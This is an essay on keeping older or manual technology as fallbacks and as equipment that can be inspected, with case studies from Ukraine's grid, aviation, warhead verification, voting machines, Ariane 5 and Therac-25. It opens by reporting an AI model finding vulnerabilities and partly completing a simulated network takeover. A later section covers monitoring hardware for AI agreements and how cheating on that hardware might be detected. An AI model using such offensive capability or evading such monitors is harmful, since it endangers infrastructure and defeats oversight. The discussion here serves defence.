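In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, which would have let an attacker crash a computer remotely, had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. OpenBSD is an operating system known for its security and often used in firewalls. The search that found the flaw ran the model about a thousand times over OpenBSD's code and also found several dozen other problems. Anthropic put the cost of the search at under $20,000.

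Another flaw had been in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, for 16 years. According to Anthropic, automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. Those runs, like the years of use, showed little about how the code handled unusual inputs. The code's age was some reason to think it reliable in normal use, but almost no evidence about what an attacker could do with it.

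Anthropic had a commercial interest in making these claims about its own product. Its claims about the flaws it described in detail are easier to trust, because the software's maintainers confirmed and fixed them. Most of the other flaws were still secret, and Anthropic said that more than 99 per cent of those it had found did not yet have a fix. It limited access to the model at first so that large software companies and maintainers could start repairing their code.

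The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the same model on a simulated company network. An attacker had to complete 32 steps, moving from one computer to the next, to take over the network, and the model succeeded in three of ten attempts. The institute cautioned that nobody was defending the network, so the result does not show that the model could take over a well-defended one. But many old control networks have few defences past the point where they connect to the business network.

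Equipment that operators rarely update is at a disadvantage even when everyone behaves responsibly, because attackers can locate a flaw by comparing the program before and after the fix. Anthropic found that its model could turn such information into a working attack with little human help, and advised organisations to install fixes faster and to use automatic updates where they can. That advice is practical for phones but not for certified flight computers or reactor protection systems, where every change needs fresh approval. Some older equipment will never get a fix because the manufacturer has closed or has dropped the product.

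Rarity may still give some protection to a machine such as the Series/1, because a model has less published material to learn from and an attacker needs a copy of the program to search. But Anthropic also reported success with programs for which it had only the machine code, so keeping source code secret is unlikely to protect a manufacturer's customers for long.

Defenders can use the same tools. A utility that holds the source code of a 30-year-old control program can now afford to have it searched for flaws, which few could before. It may find some that it cannot fix without stopping the plant or renewing an approval. Until it can fix them, it can remove connections, switch off unused functions, and put a one-way link between the equipment and the office network. These measures don't depend on finding every flaw in the old program, and they work equally well on a new one.

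## Keeping manual and older equipment as a fallback

An operator who has removed unnecessary connections still needs a way to carry on if an attacker gets in or the main system simply breaks. Older or hand-operated equipment can provide one if it meets four conditions:

- Independence. The event that disables the main system must leave the fallback working.
- Capacity. The fallback must do enough of the work, and keep doing it until the main system returns.
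- People. Staff must know how to use the equipment and be able to get to it.
- Exercise. Someone must run it regularly, because idle equipment can break without anyone noticing.

If each condition held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the fallback would work only about two times in three.

Regular testing makes a large difference even for simple machines. Suppose a standby generator breaks down about once in ten years and nobody notices until the next test. If staff test it every year and repair any fault at once, it will be out of action about 5 per cent of the time. If they test it every five years, it will be out of action about 21 per cent of the time.

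The hardwired backups in nuclear plants act automatically, but most fallbacks in other industries depend on people.

### The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power distributors

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers at more than 50 substations belonging to three Ukrainian electricity distributors. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). At two of the companies, staff watched the intruders move the cursors on their screens. The US government later blamed Russian state hackers.

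The attackers had spent months inside the companies' office networks after employees opened malicious email attachments. They stole passwords and used them to log in to the control systems. Lee and Conway, two of the investigators, point out in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack* that the attackers did not need a flaw in the control software, because opening breakers is one of its normal functions.

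The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They corrupted the converters that carried commands from the control centres to equipment in the substations. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (E-ISAC and SANS, 2016) reports that dispatchers could not have closed the breakers remotely even if they had recovered their workstations. The attackers also wiped computers and flooded call centres with automated calls. One distributor, Kyivoblenergo, said the calls stopped it from learning where the outages were, according to *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2017).

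Some of the companies' computers and telephones had backup power supplies, but the attackers used a remote management connection to schedule the supplies to shut down. The supplies could protect against an ordinary power cut, but they were not independent of the network that the attackers had entered.

Manual controls at the substations allowed staff to restore power after the cyberattack on the Ukrainian grid. Staff shut down the computerised control system, and crews went to the substations, switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* puts the restoration time at three to six hours. Kyivoblenergo had reconnected all of its 80,000 affected customers by 6:56 p.m., less than three and a half hours after the attack began.

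Lee and Conway credit operators who still knew how to run the network by hand, because they already dealt with lightning strikes and broken equipment that way. These ordinary faults had, in effect, given them years of practice. The job was also easier because a local distribution network keeps supplying power as long as nobody changes the position of its breakers. SANS notes that utilities have lost their control computers without any outage. The crews had to restore the right connections, but not adjust every substation from minute to minute.

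They were also lucky in some ways. The attack cut off only about 130 megawatts of demand. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that the weather was unusually mild for December, and that hospitals and other critical services routinely kept generators. The same six hours without power could have done far more harm in severe cold.

### Months without the usual controls

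The companies restored power in hours but took much longer to restore normal operation. Two months after the attack, all three were still working under "constrained operations", according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. Idaho National Laboratory says they still could not operate the substation breakers remotely at that point. Lee and Conway said in 2026 that the companies lost automation for almost a year. Recovery took so long partly because the manufacturer could not repair the corrupted converters.

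This affects how many people a fallback needs. A small team can visit substations in turn during a six-hour emergency. Keeping one person at each of 50 substations day and night takes at least 210 people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays or illness. The Ukrainian companies may not have needed someone at every site all the time, but a utility that plans only for a short emergency could run short of staff if manual operation continues for weeks.

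Attackers can also adapt to a fallback that has worked. In December 2016 another attack cut power to part of Kyiv. Lee and Conway say that malicious software did in 45 seconds what had taken 20 people 45 minutes in 2015. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the software also tried to disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment when the current becomes dangerous. Crews restoring power by hand might then have reconnected unprotected lines. The attempt failed because of an error in the attackers' code, but if Slowik is right, they had planned for the kind of manual recovery that had restored power in 2015.

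### The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act

In the United States, the 2015 attack inspired a bill from Senators Angus King and Jim Risch, first introduced in June 2016. The senators said the blackout could have been worse if Ukraine had not relied on manual technology (Office of Senator Angus King, *King, Risch Reintroduce Legislation to Protect Energy Grid from Cyber-Attacks*, 2017). Their "retro" approach was to study whether analog devices and human operators could replace some computer-connected controls in the most critical parts of the grid. With those replacements, an attacker would have to reach the equipment in person.

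The bill did not specify a device, but Power Magazine's *Senators Renew Push for Return to Analog in Grid Cybersecurity Bill* reports that Idaho National Laboratory was working on what it called a "disrupter", a physical barrier between the computers and critical equipment. Such a barrier might prevent the kind of damage caused in the laboratory's 2007 Aurora experiment, when researchers wrecked a diesel generator by remotely connecting it to the grid while the two were out of step. A separate analog device that checks whether the generator and grid are in step could block that connection, whatever command the computer sent.

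Lee supported using analog equipment against attacks like Aurora, but he warned that utilities would still need other defences against attackers who misused a system's normal functions, as they had in Ukraine. A simple device can block a command that is always dangerous, but grid operators have to open breakers as part of their normal work, so a device that blocked every command to open a breaker would make the grid unmanageable.

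The Senate passed the bill in December 2018, but the House version did not get out of committee. The sponsors tried again in January 2019, and Congress added the measure to its annual defence act, which became law that December. According to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), the bill authorised $10 million for a two-year pilot programme at the national laboratories and $1.5 million for a working group and reports. Companies would take part voluntarily, and the government gained no new power to regulate them.

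The Department of Energy set up a task force, and 35 organisations contributed to its work, according to Industrial Cyber's *DOE highlights work carried out by SEI ETF*. The Department of Energy's *CESER’s Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force Shares Jointly-Developed Work Portfolio* lists the main products:

- 20 new categories of weaknesses in industrial control systems
- model designs for energy companies' control networks
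- an interactive guide to security standards
- a planned national strategy for "cyber-informed engineering", which means considering attacks while designing physical equipment

These can help utilities isolate and protect their controls, but none of the listed products is an analog device or a trial of running part of the American grid by hand. The programme therefore did not show whether the sponsors' original idea would work at the scale of an American utility.

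### Could a modern grid run by hand?

Rob Manning, a vice president at the Electric Power Research Institute, told Power Magazine that he didn't know how utilities would insert analog devices into today's grid, which is much more complex than the one those devices used to control. He expected unintended consequences. Newer technology has made the grid more reliable and lets it absorb renewable energy and adjust customers' demand, and Manning thought returning to analog would compromise these functions.

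Staffing is another difficulty. SANS praised the Ukrainian crews but warned that utilities that rely more on automation may be unable to restore large parts of their networks in the same way. The Senate committee acknowledged that Ukraine's grid was more manual than those of most American utilities. That difference is a reason to doubt that American utilities could repeat Ukraine's success, which the sponsors took as a reason to bring back manual controls.

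Manning's objection is strongest against running the whole grid by hand. Crews might still be able to restore supply to hospitals, water pumps and a few other priorities while engineers rebuilt the computers. In Route Fifty's *Plan to Dumb-Down the Power Grid In Name of Cybersecurity Passes Senate*, Chris Cummiskey, a former Homeland Security official, similarly described analog technology as a way to speed up recovery before going back to digital controls. A utility would have to choose its priorities in advance, make sure the relevant breakers can be worked by hand, and count how many people could reach them.

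An operator would also have to test its fallback plan. After an attack wiped Ukrainian computers in January 2022, CISA told American operators to test their manual controls in case their networks became unavailable or untrustworthy (Industrial Cyber, *CISA warns ICS, OT operators in wake of WhisperGate malware attacks*). The agency had already advised companies, in its alert on the 2015 attack, to practise for a control system that was working against them. This is harder than practising for a breakdown, because staff have to decide when to stop trusting a system that still appears to work.

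### Radio beacons in case satellite navigation fails

Planners in American aviation decided in advance how much capacity the fallback for satellite navigation needed. Most aircraft now navigate by satellite, mainly with GPS, but the FAA is keeping part of an older network of ground radio beacons, called VORs, as a backup. Each beacon broadcasts one signal that is the same in every direction and another that varies with direction. A receiver compares the two to find the aircraft's bearing from the beacon, and bearings from two beacons give its position.

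A 2016 FAA policy listed 308 VOR radio navigation beacons for closure. The agency plans to keep about 590 of the 896 it had, as the VOR Minimum Operational Network. The network is meant to ensure that a pilot who loses GPS anywhere in the contiguous United States is within 100 nautical miles of an airport with an instrument approach that works without it. A light aircraft flying at 120 knots would cover that distance in 50 minutes. Outside the western mountains, the network should give almost continuous coverage at 5,000 feet above the ground.

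The beacons do not need GPS, and they use different frequencies and much stronger signals, so a GPS jammer should not affect them. Jamming can also be accidental, as in January 2022, when a stray transmission disrupted GPS around Denver for about 33 hours. Flying from beacon to beacon is less direct than satellite navigation, so the network cannot handle traffic as efficiently. However, the network only has to get aircraft through the affected area or down to a safe landing. If GPS fails, many airliners can also calculate their position from their distances to other ground stations.

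The network also meets the test for deliberate retention. The FAA had a newer system, decided which beacons it could close and recorded why it was keeping the others. Ukraine's manual controls, by contrast, seem to have survived mainly because the companies had automated less.

Regular use of the beacons is harder to guarantee. American pilots must generally check a VOR receiver's accuracy within the 30 days before relying on it for a flight on instruments, unless the receiver is maintained under an approved procedure. The check exercises the receiver but does little to show whether a pilot who normally follows a moving map can still work out a position from two bearings.

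### The USS John S. McCain

The US Navy returned to older controls after the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker near Singapore on 21 August 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship's touchscreens let the crew transfer control of steering and engine power between stations on the bridge. The crew had the equipment to control the ship but could not tell how it was set.

Shortly before the collision, the captain ordered a second sailor to take over the throttles while the helmsman continued to steer. The crew accidentally transferred the steering as well, so the helmsman thought it had failed. When the second sailor tried to slow the ship, only one of its two propeller shafts slowed, because the throttles on the screen were not linked. According to the Navy's investigation, the other shaft kept its setting for 68 seconds. The ship turned left across the tanker's path. The crew regained steering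 about three minutes after the helmsman reported the problem, too late to avoid the collision.

The NTSB concluded in its 2019 report that the design of the touchscreen controls had made the crew's errors more likely. Physical throttles would have let the sailor see and feel that the two levers were in different positions. The crew was also using a backup mode, called "backup manual", for routine steering. Unlike the normal mode, it allowed one station to take the steering from another without the agreement of the crew there. This fits Perrow's argument that extra safeguards can create new kinds of accident.

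In August 2019, after sailors said in surveys that they preferred physical throttles, the Navy said it would put them back on destroyers with these touchscreens. But the NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures, rather than to the screens. Some of the sailors on the bridge had come temporarily from a cruiser with a different steering system. Physical throttles would have made one of the errors easier to notice, but a crew that did not understand how to transfer steering could still have lost control of the ship.

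### How manual skill fades

Researchers have measured the loss of manual skill most often in airline pilots. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator, using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings each month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. The two groups flew different types of aircraft, so lack of practice may not explain the whole difference.

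For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator at varying levels of automation. The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse at these tasks.

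The two studies differ on how well manual flying skills last. The larger one was better able to detect small differences, so the skills may decline measurably and still be good enough for a safe landing. Casner and colleagues found that pilots got worse at keeping track of the situation, which is probably more worrying for other industries. Closing a breaker by hand is fairly easy to relearn, but judging whether closing it is safe when the control-room display is blank takes an up-to-date understanding of the whole network.

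Skill may also fade quickly. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed at the same time, but it suggests that even experienced people can get worse at a task within months of receiving automated help.

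### What drills can recover

Frequent short practice appears to work better than an annual refresher. Anderson and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned health workers to practise cardiopulmonary resuscitation on a dummy at different intervals, and about 170 completed the trial. After a year, 58 per cent of those who practised monthly performed excellently, compared with 26 per cent of those who practised every three months, 21 per cent every six months and 15 per cent once a year. Resuscitation is a short physical task, so these intervals may not suit a control room, but the trial is a reason not to assume that one exercise a year is enough.

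The content of the drill also matters. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner and two colleagues gave 18 airline pilots emergencies such as a stall or an engine failure. The pilots responded consistently when the emergency came in the form they knew from training, but more slowly and less consistently when the same kind of emergency came unexpectedly. A utility that announces the date of its manual drill and rehearses the same fault every year may learn little about how its staff would cope with an attack.

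Operators can also use the older method during normal work. In January 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions were suitable. A power company could run one district without its central controls for a few hours on a quiet day, and a company that uses an AI service could have staff do the work without it. Staff get practice with real equipment, and the company learns whether it has enough people. This carries some risk to customers, so the company should start with a small area and keep the normal controls ready to take over.

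## Choosing old technology because it can be inspected

Manual controls and radio beacons are worth keeping if they work when the main system fails. Some older equipment is instead attractive because people can check for themselves what it does. This matters most when two parties must rely on the same device and neither trusts the other.

### A device that two rivals must believe

If the United States and Russia agreed to dismantle some nuclear warheads, the host, the country that owns a warhead, would have to convince the other side's inspectors that it was a real warhead. Warheads contain radioactive material, and the gamma rays they give off depend on their materials, mass and shape. An inspector who saw the full gamma-ray measurements could work out secrets of the design.

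Engineers have tried to solve this with an information barrier, a measuring device that keeps the readings inside and shows only a pass or a fail. The host fears the device will leak secrets, and the inspector fears it is rigged. Either side could remove its own fear by building the device, but that would worsen the other's.

In the early 2000s, Russian inspectors visiting the United States saw only a green light from a detector measuring weapon components behind concrete walls. One of them said the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery, as Princeton engineer Alexander Glaser recalls in Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*.

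Most designers of information barriers tried to keep them simple but failed. One American system used five computers, and a later one ran on Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser (2019) report in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that no device had satisfied both sides after about thirty years of work.

### The Apple IIe prototype

Kütt and Glaser built their own information barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, whereas a modern processor has billions. The device compares each object with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Inspectors might choose that warhead at random from those mounted on missiles.

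A measurement has five steps:

1. A crystal of sodium iodide flashes when it absorbs a gamma ray, and a light sensor turns the flash into an electrical pulse. Gamma rays with more energy produce higher pulses.
2. An added circuit board converts the height of each pulse into a number from 0 to 255, and the computer counts how often each number occurs.
3. The count stops at 262,144 pulses. At the expected rate of 2,000 a second, this takes a little over two minutes.
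4. The program corrects the energy scale, using gamma rays of a known energy from thorium welding rods placed around the crystal.
5. It merges the 256 channels into 12 broad energy bins and compares them with the template.

The comparison uses a chi-squared test:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Mᵢ is the measured count in bin i, Tᵢ is the template's count, and the sum runs over all 12 bins. Radioactive decay is random, so the counts vary between measurements of the same object. A bin's count typically varies by about the square root of its average, or 150 for a bin that averages 22,500. A difference of that size adds 1 to the score, whatever the bin's average. If chance were the only source of differences, a genuine object would score about 12.

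The table shows the calculation for three bins, using invented counts. The altered object contains an extra source that adds gamma rays to the middle bin. Because the measurement stops at a fixed total, the other two bins each lose 3 per cent of their counts.

| Energy bin | Template | Same object again | Adds to χ² | Altered object | Adds to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40,000 | 40,150 | 0.56 | 38,800 | 36 |
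| Middle | 22,500 | 22,380 | 0.64 | 24,000 | 100 |
| High | 10,000 | 9,970 | 0.09 | 9,700 | 9 |
| Total | 72,500 | 72,500 | 1.3 | 72,500 | 145 |

Only about 2 per cent of the counts have moved, but the altered object's score is more than 100 times as high.

Kütt and Glaser tested the prototype on small laboratory sources instead of warheads. They used cobalt-60 to represent the genuine object and the same cobalt with a little caesium-137 to represent a fake. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of scores were clearly separate. They set the pass mark at 100, but in a real inspection the parties would have to negotiate it. In another test, the prototype performed essentially as well as a modern detector system.

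The 150 correct results rule out only an error rate above about 2 per cent, by the zero-failure bound, and nobody tried to cheat in the tests. The tests are still good evidence that a 1970s processor is fast enough for this job, but they don't show whether rivals would trust it.

### Two reasons to trust an old chip

Kütt and Glaser's first reason for using an old chip is that its limited capabilities leave little room to hide anything. Their whole program takes up about 4,000 bytes and needs less than 1,500 bytes of additional memory. Their second reason is that the chip was designed before anyone had specified this kind of inspection, so its designers could not have planned to cheat in one. A flaw that happened to help a cheat would probably have come to light in the forty years since.

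The 6502's design is also unusually well known. Enthusiasts have photographed it, worked out its complete circuit from the photographs and built a working copy from separate transistors. Kütt told Princeton Engineering that scientists can "literally check every transistor".

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because faking a pass takes almost no computing power and could be done with a green LED and a battery. The small program makes cheating easier to find, but only if both sides can read the program and confirm that the device is running it.

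The Nedap ES3B, a Dutch voting machine, ran a small program, but voters could not check it because the manufacturer kept the software secret. About 90 per cent of Dutch voters used the machine, which had a processor design from 1979 and 16 kilobytes of working memory. In *Studying the Nedap/Groenendaal ES3B voting computer*, the campaigners Gonggrijp and Hengeveld call it a "vintage system". In 2006 they borrowed and bought some of the machines, and within about a month they had installed their own software that misreported election results.

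The second reason holds only if the chip is old. A manufacturer still produces the 6502, so a chip bought today may have been made after Kütt and Glaser published their idea. A cheat could also put a modern chip in an old package. The 6502's transistors are so large that a copy made with modern ones would have plenty of room for hidden circuits. Kütt and Glaser plan to study ways to detect this, such as comparing X-ray images of a chip with the known design or proving its age. Each side could X-ray the chip with its own equipment before it had been near a warhead, when it would hold no secrets.

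The rest of the prototype needs the same scrutiny. Its two new circuit boards include a bought-in power module and a commercial chip that converts the pulses into numbers. Every reading passes through that chip, so a rigged one could send false numbers to a processor that has not been tampered with. The researchers have published the boards' designs and say that separate parts could easily replace the power module. But the designs do not show what is inside a bought chip, so the two sides would have to examine the converter as closely as the processor or build one from simpler parts.

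An old processor also limits what the device can do. Glaser and Kutt (2018) acknowledge in *Vintage Verification* that they had to optimise the data processing heavily for the hardware. They succeeded because the task is essentially a comparison of 12 numbers. The same processor could not practically check a large AI model. Even at one byte per cycle, which is faster than it can read, a 6502 running at one million cycles a second would need more than 11 days to read a trillion-byte model once.

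### The return to paper ballots

Elections pose a similar problem with millions of people involved. The losing side has to believe the result, but nobody is allowed to see how anyone else voted.

In the Netherlands, 97.7 per cent of municipalities used voting machines in the local elections of March 2006. *Voting with confidence* (2007), published on 27 September by the government's Election Process Advisory Commission, concluded that paper ballots were preferable because every voter can understand and watch the process, and officials can recount the ballots. The government announced the same day that it would withdraw the regulation for approving voting machines, and on 1 October a court cancelled the approval of the Nedap machines, according to NDI's *Netherlands* (2013). The country then went back to paper ballots nationwide.

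The commission acknowledged that counting by hand is slow and prone to error, and that some municipalities reported needing many more staff. Between 0.3 and 0.4 per cent of paper votes were blank or invalid. The commission therefore recommended new equipment that would still produce a record voters could check. One machine would print a ballot for the voter to check and put in a box, and another would count the ballots in an estimated 15 to 30 minutes per polling station.

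The machines also threatened ballot secrecy. *Voting and tempest* calls this the crucial issue in the Dutch decision, because radio signals from a machine's display could reveal votes to an eavesdropper. The host of a warhead inspection has a similar fear of leaks. An Apple IIe also gives off radio signals, so a working version of Kütt and Glaser's device would need shielding.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2009) went further, requiring that citizens be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge". About two million people had voted on Nedap machines in the 2005 parliamentary election. On 3 March 2009 the court ruled that using the machines had been unconstitutional, though it let the election result stand.

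The government had relied on official tests of sample machines, seals and other security measures, but the court held that none of these could replace the citizen's own check. Publishing the software would not be enough either, since only specialists can judge it. The judges were also worried about common-cause failure in the machines' software. Altering many paper votes, by contrast, takes great effort and carries a high risk of discovery. The judges would still accept a voting machine if, for example, it also printed a record that the voter could check before casting the vote and that officials could recount.

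The 6502 would fail the German test because most people could not interpret a photograph of its transistors. This matters less for warhead inspection, since both governments employ people who can read a circuit. An operator who wants inspectable equipment therefore has to decide first who will inspect it.

### Old or merely simple

Age helps with inspection only when the design is also simple and well known to the public. Paper ballots and the 6502 meet both conditions. The Nedap machine was old and fairly simple, but its design was secret. As with isolation, a new product can often provide the same protection. A new chip with a few thousand transistors and a published design would be as easy to check as the 6502, and would lack only the argument based on the 6502's date.

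Britain and Norway took a similar approach to warhead inspection, building a device around a modern but basic microcontroller and publishing its circuit diagrams and software. Glaser thought it had still become too complicated, because people kept adding features until nobody fully understood it. One practical advantage of the Apple IIe may be that it leaves designers little room to add features.

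### Proposals for checking AI agreements

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would face a version of the warhead problem. Each would want proof that the others' data centres were following the rules, without revealing its own models. Researchers working on this have adopted the idea of simple hardware, but they do not cite its age as a reason to trust it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests attaching separate monitoring devices to AI chips to record their data traffic or power use. All parties would use the same designs, which should be "as simple as possible, mutually vetted, open-source". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) adds that a secure monitoring computer could be easier to make than a secure advanced AI chip because it has less work to do.

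The same reasoning applies to software. Baker and colleagues note that the Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, and people found over 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years despite decades of scrutiny. Long use and public knowledge were not enough to make Linux secure, because it was too large and kept changing. Some programs that isolate other programs from one another have only tens of thousands of lines, so experts could audit them much more thoroughly.

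Baker and colleagues also propose scanning the monitoring devices and taking a random sample apart. If a cheat had altered one device in 100, dismantling 300 would give about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered device, assuming that inspectors recognised it. If only 10 devices in a million had been altered, the same sample would give about a 0.3 per cent chance. Monitoring every AI chip closely could take millions of devices, so sampling is better at detecting widespread cheating than a few well-placed altered devices.

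Older hardware appears in this literature mainly as an obstacle. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) uses the term "legacy hardware" for advanced chips already in circulation that have no built-in way to report how their owners use them. Governments might have to add monitoring equipment to these chips or phase them out.

A simple monitor can also miss things. A power meter gives only a rough idea of what a chip is calculating, and Baker and colleagues think such methods suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly small amount of undeclared computing. Closer checks involve rerunning parts of the AI work, which needs powerful chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes doing the reruns on separate hardware and using minimal devices to compare results and control what information gets out. Only one side would need to trust each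 minimal device, which would avoid the problem that Kütt and Glaser set out to solve.

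## When an old design is used in new conditions

Inspectors can confirm that a chip or program matches its published design, but the design may still be wrong for the job. People who move old equipment to a new job usually rely on its service record, which applies only to the conditions in which the equipment was used.

A failure rate is an average over all the inputs a system receives in use. Suppose a program mishandles 1 in 100 inputs of an unusual kind and handles all others correctly. If one input in a million is unusual, the program fails once in 100 million inputs. In a job where one input in 100 is unusual, the same program fails once in 10,000. If the unusual inputs never occurred in the old job, a record without failures, however long, would give no information about them.

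Operating conditions also include how long a system runs, which other safety devices surround it and how its operators behave. Engineers misjudged one or more of these in each of the four cases below.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, broke up less than a minute into its flight. It had two inertial reference systems, units that use gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure where a rocket is pointing and how it is moving. Their software was practically the same as the software on the older Ariane 4. Furniss, a journalist for Flight International, reported that the unit had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches.

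The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the conversion of one number. Before lift-off, the rocket's inertial reference unit aligns itself by finding which way is down and which is north. To check the alignment, it calculates a value called horizontal bias, which depends on the horizontal speed it senses. The program converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. A larger value caused an error.

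Ariane 4 never gained enough horizontal speed in its first 40 seconds to reach that limit, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast. A hypothetical peak value of 10,000 on Ariane 4 would have been 50,000 on Ariane 5.

The rocket then failed in five steps:

1. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the conversion failed in the backup unit. The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error, and it did.
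2. The active unit, which ran the same program and sensed the same motion, shut down about 0.05 seconds later.
3. The active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data.
4. The main computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air broke it up.

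The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board blamed the shutdown rule on a habit of planning only for random hardware faults. Switching to the second unit makes sense if a part breaks in the first, but when both run the same faulty program, the rule shuts down two units that have nothing physically wrong with them.

Ariane 5 did not need the calculation that failed. On earlier Arianes, engineers had let alignment continue after lift-off so that a late pause in the countdown would not force them to repeat a procedure lasting 45 minutes or more. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown, but the project kept the feature so that the rocket would share software with Ariane 4. The board presumed that the engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4 unless they had to.

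That is usually a sensible rule, but the engineers also needed evidence that the unchanged code would work on the new rocket. They had identified seven variables that could cause a conversion error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the processor's workload, because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no sign that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

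Simulation tests of the whole flight control system could also have exposed the problem. In 1992 the project team decided to run these tests with software models of the two units instead of the real units, partly because it considered the units already qualified. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

By the zero-failure bound, 57 successful launches rule out only failure rates above about one in 19. A much longer record would not have exposed the problem, because on an Ariane 4 the value could not reach the limit.

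### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed 11, according to Feitelson. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For electron treatment it used a weak beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For X-rays it used a beam roughly 100 times stronger and placed a metal target and a filter in its path. The target turned the electrons into X-rays, and the filter absorbed much of the radiation. Firing the strong beam without the target and filter could kill a patient.

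The Therac-20, an earlier model, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against radiation overdoses. AECL reused some of the older machines' software in the Therac-25 but left out the independent hardware protection. According to Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015), the design relied on "the controlling computer alone for safety".

One of the software errors appeared when operators typed quickly. If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, the program could miss part of the correction. The screen then showed the right treatment even though the machine was set up wrongly. Two patients at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, died after overdoses of this kind in 1986. The fault became more likely as operators gained experience and typed faster.

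The Therac-20 contained the same software error, according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, but its interlocks limited the consequences. Students learning to use a Therac-20 at the University of Chicago often blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers by entering settings in unusual ways. This seemed like a nuisance until the Tyler accidents became known and a physicist at the university traced the problem to the software error. The fuses had been blowing because an interlock was preventing an accident.

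The old machine's safety record reflects both its program and its interlocks, so it gives little information about the program alone. In an invented example, a program sets up a dangerous beam once in 10,000 treatments, and the interlocks fail to stop it once in 1,000 of those times. The machine will overdose a patient once in 10 million treatments with the interlocks, and once in 10,000 without them.

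AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors because the company believed that testing and use on earlier machines had reduced them. The analysis still put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

Correcting the data-entry fault would not have made the Therac-25 safe. The January 1987 overdose in Yakima, Washington, came from a different fault. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass through part of the program, and the program then skipped a check on the machine's position. AECL's later changes included a circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse of high energy and current. Leveson and Turner describe it as independent protection against many hardware and software faults, including undiscovered ones.

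Only partial information exists about how AECL developed the software, because nobody officially investigated the accidents, according to Leveson's *Medical Devices*. The lesson about independent protection has been slow to spread. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

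The US Army designed the Patriot air-defence system to protect Europe from Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. The Army expected crews to run the system for only a few hours in one place before moving it to avoid detection. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews kept Patriots in fixed positions to defend against Scud ballistic missiles, which flew at about five times the speed of sound. On 25 February, a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours when it failed to track a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

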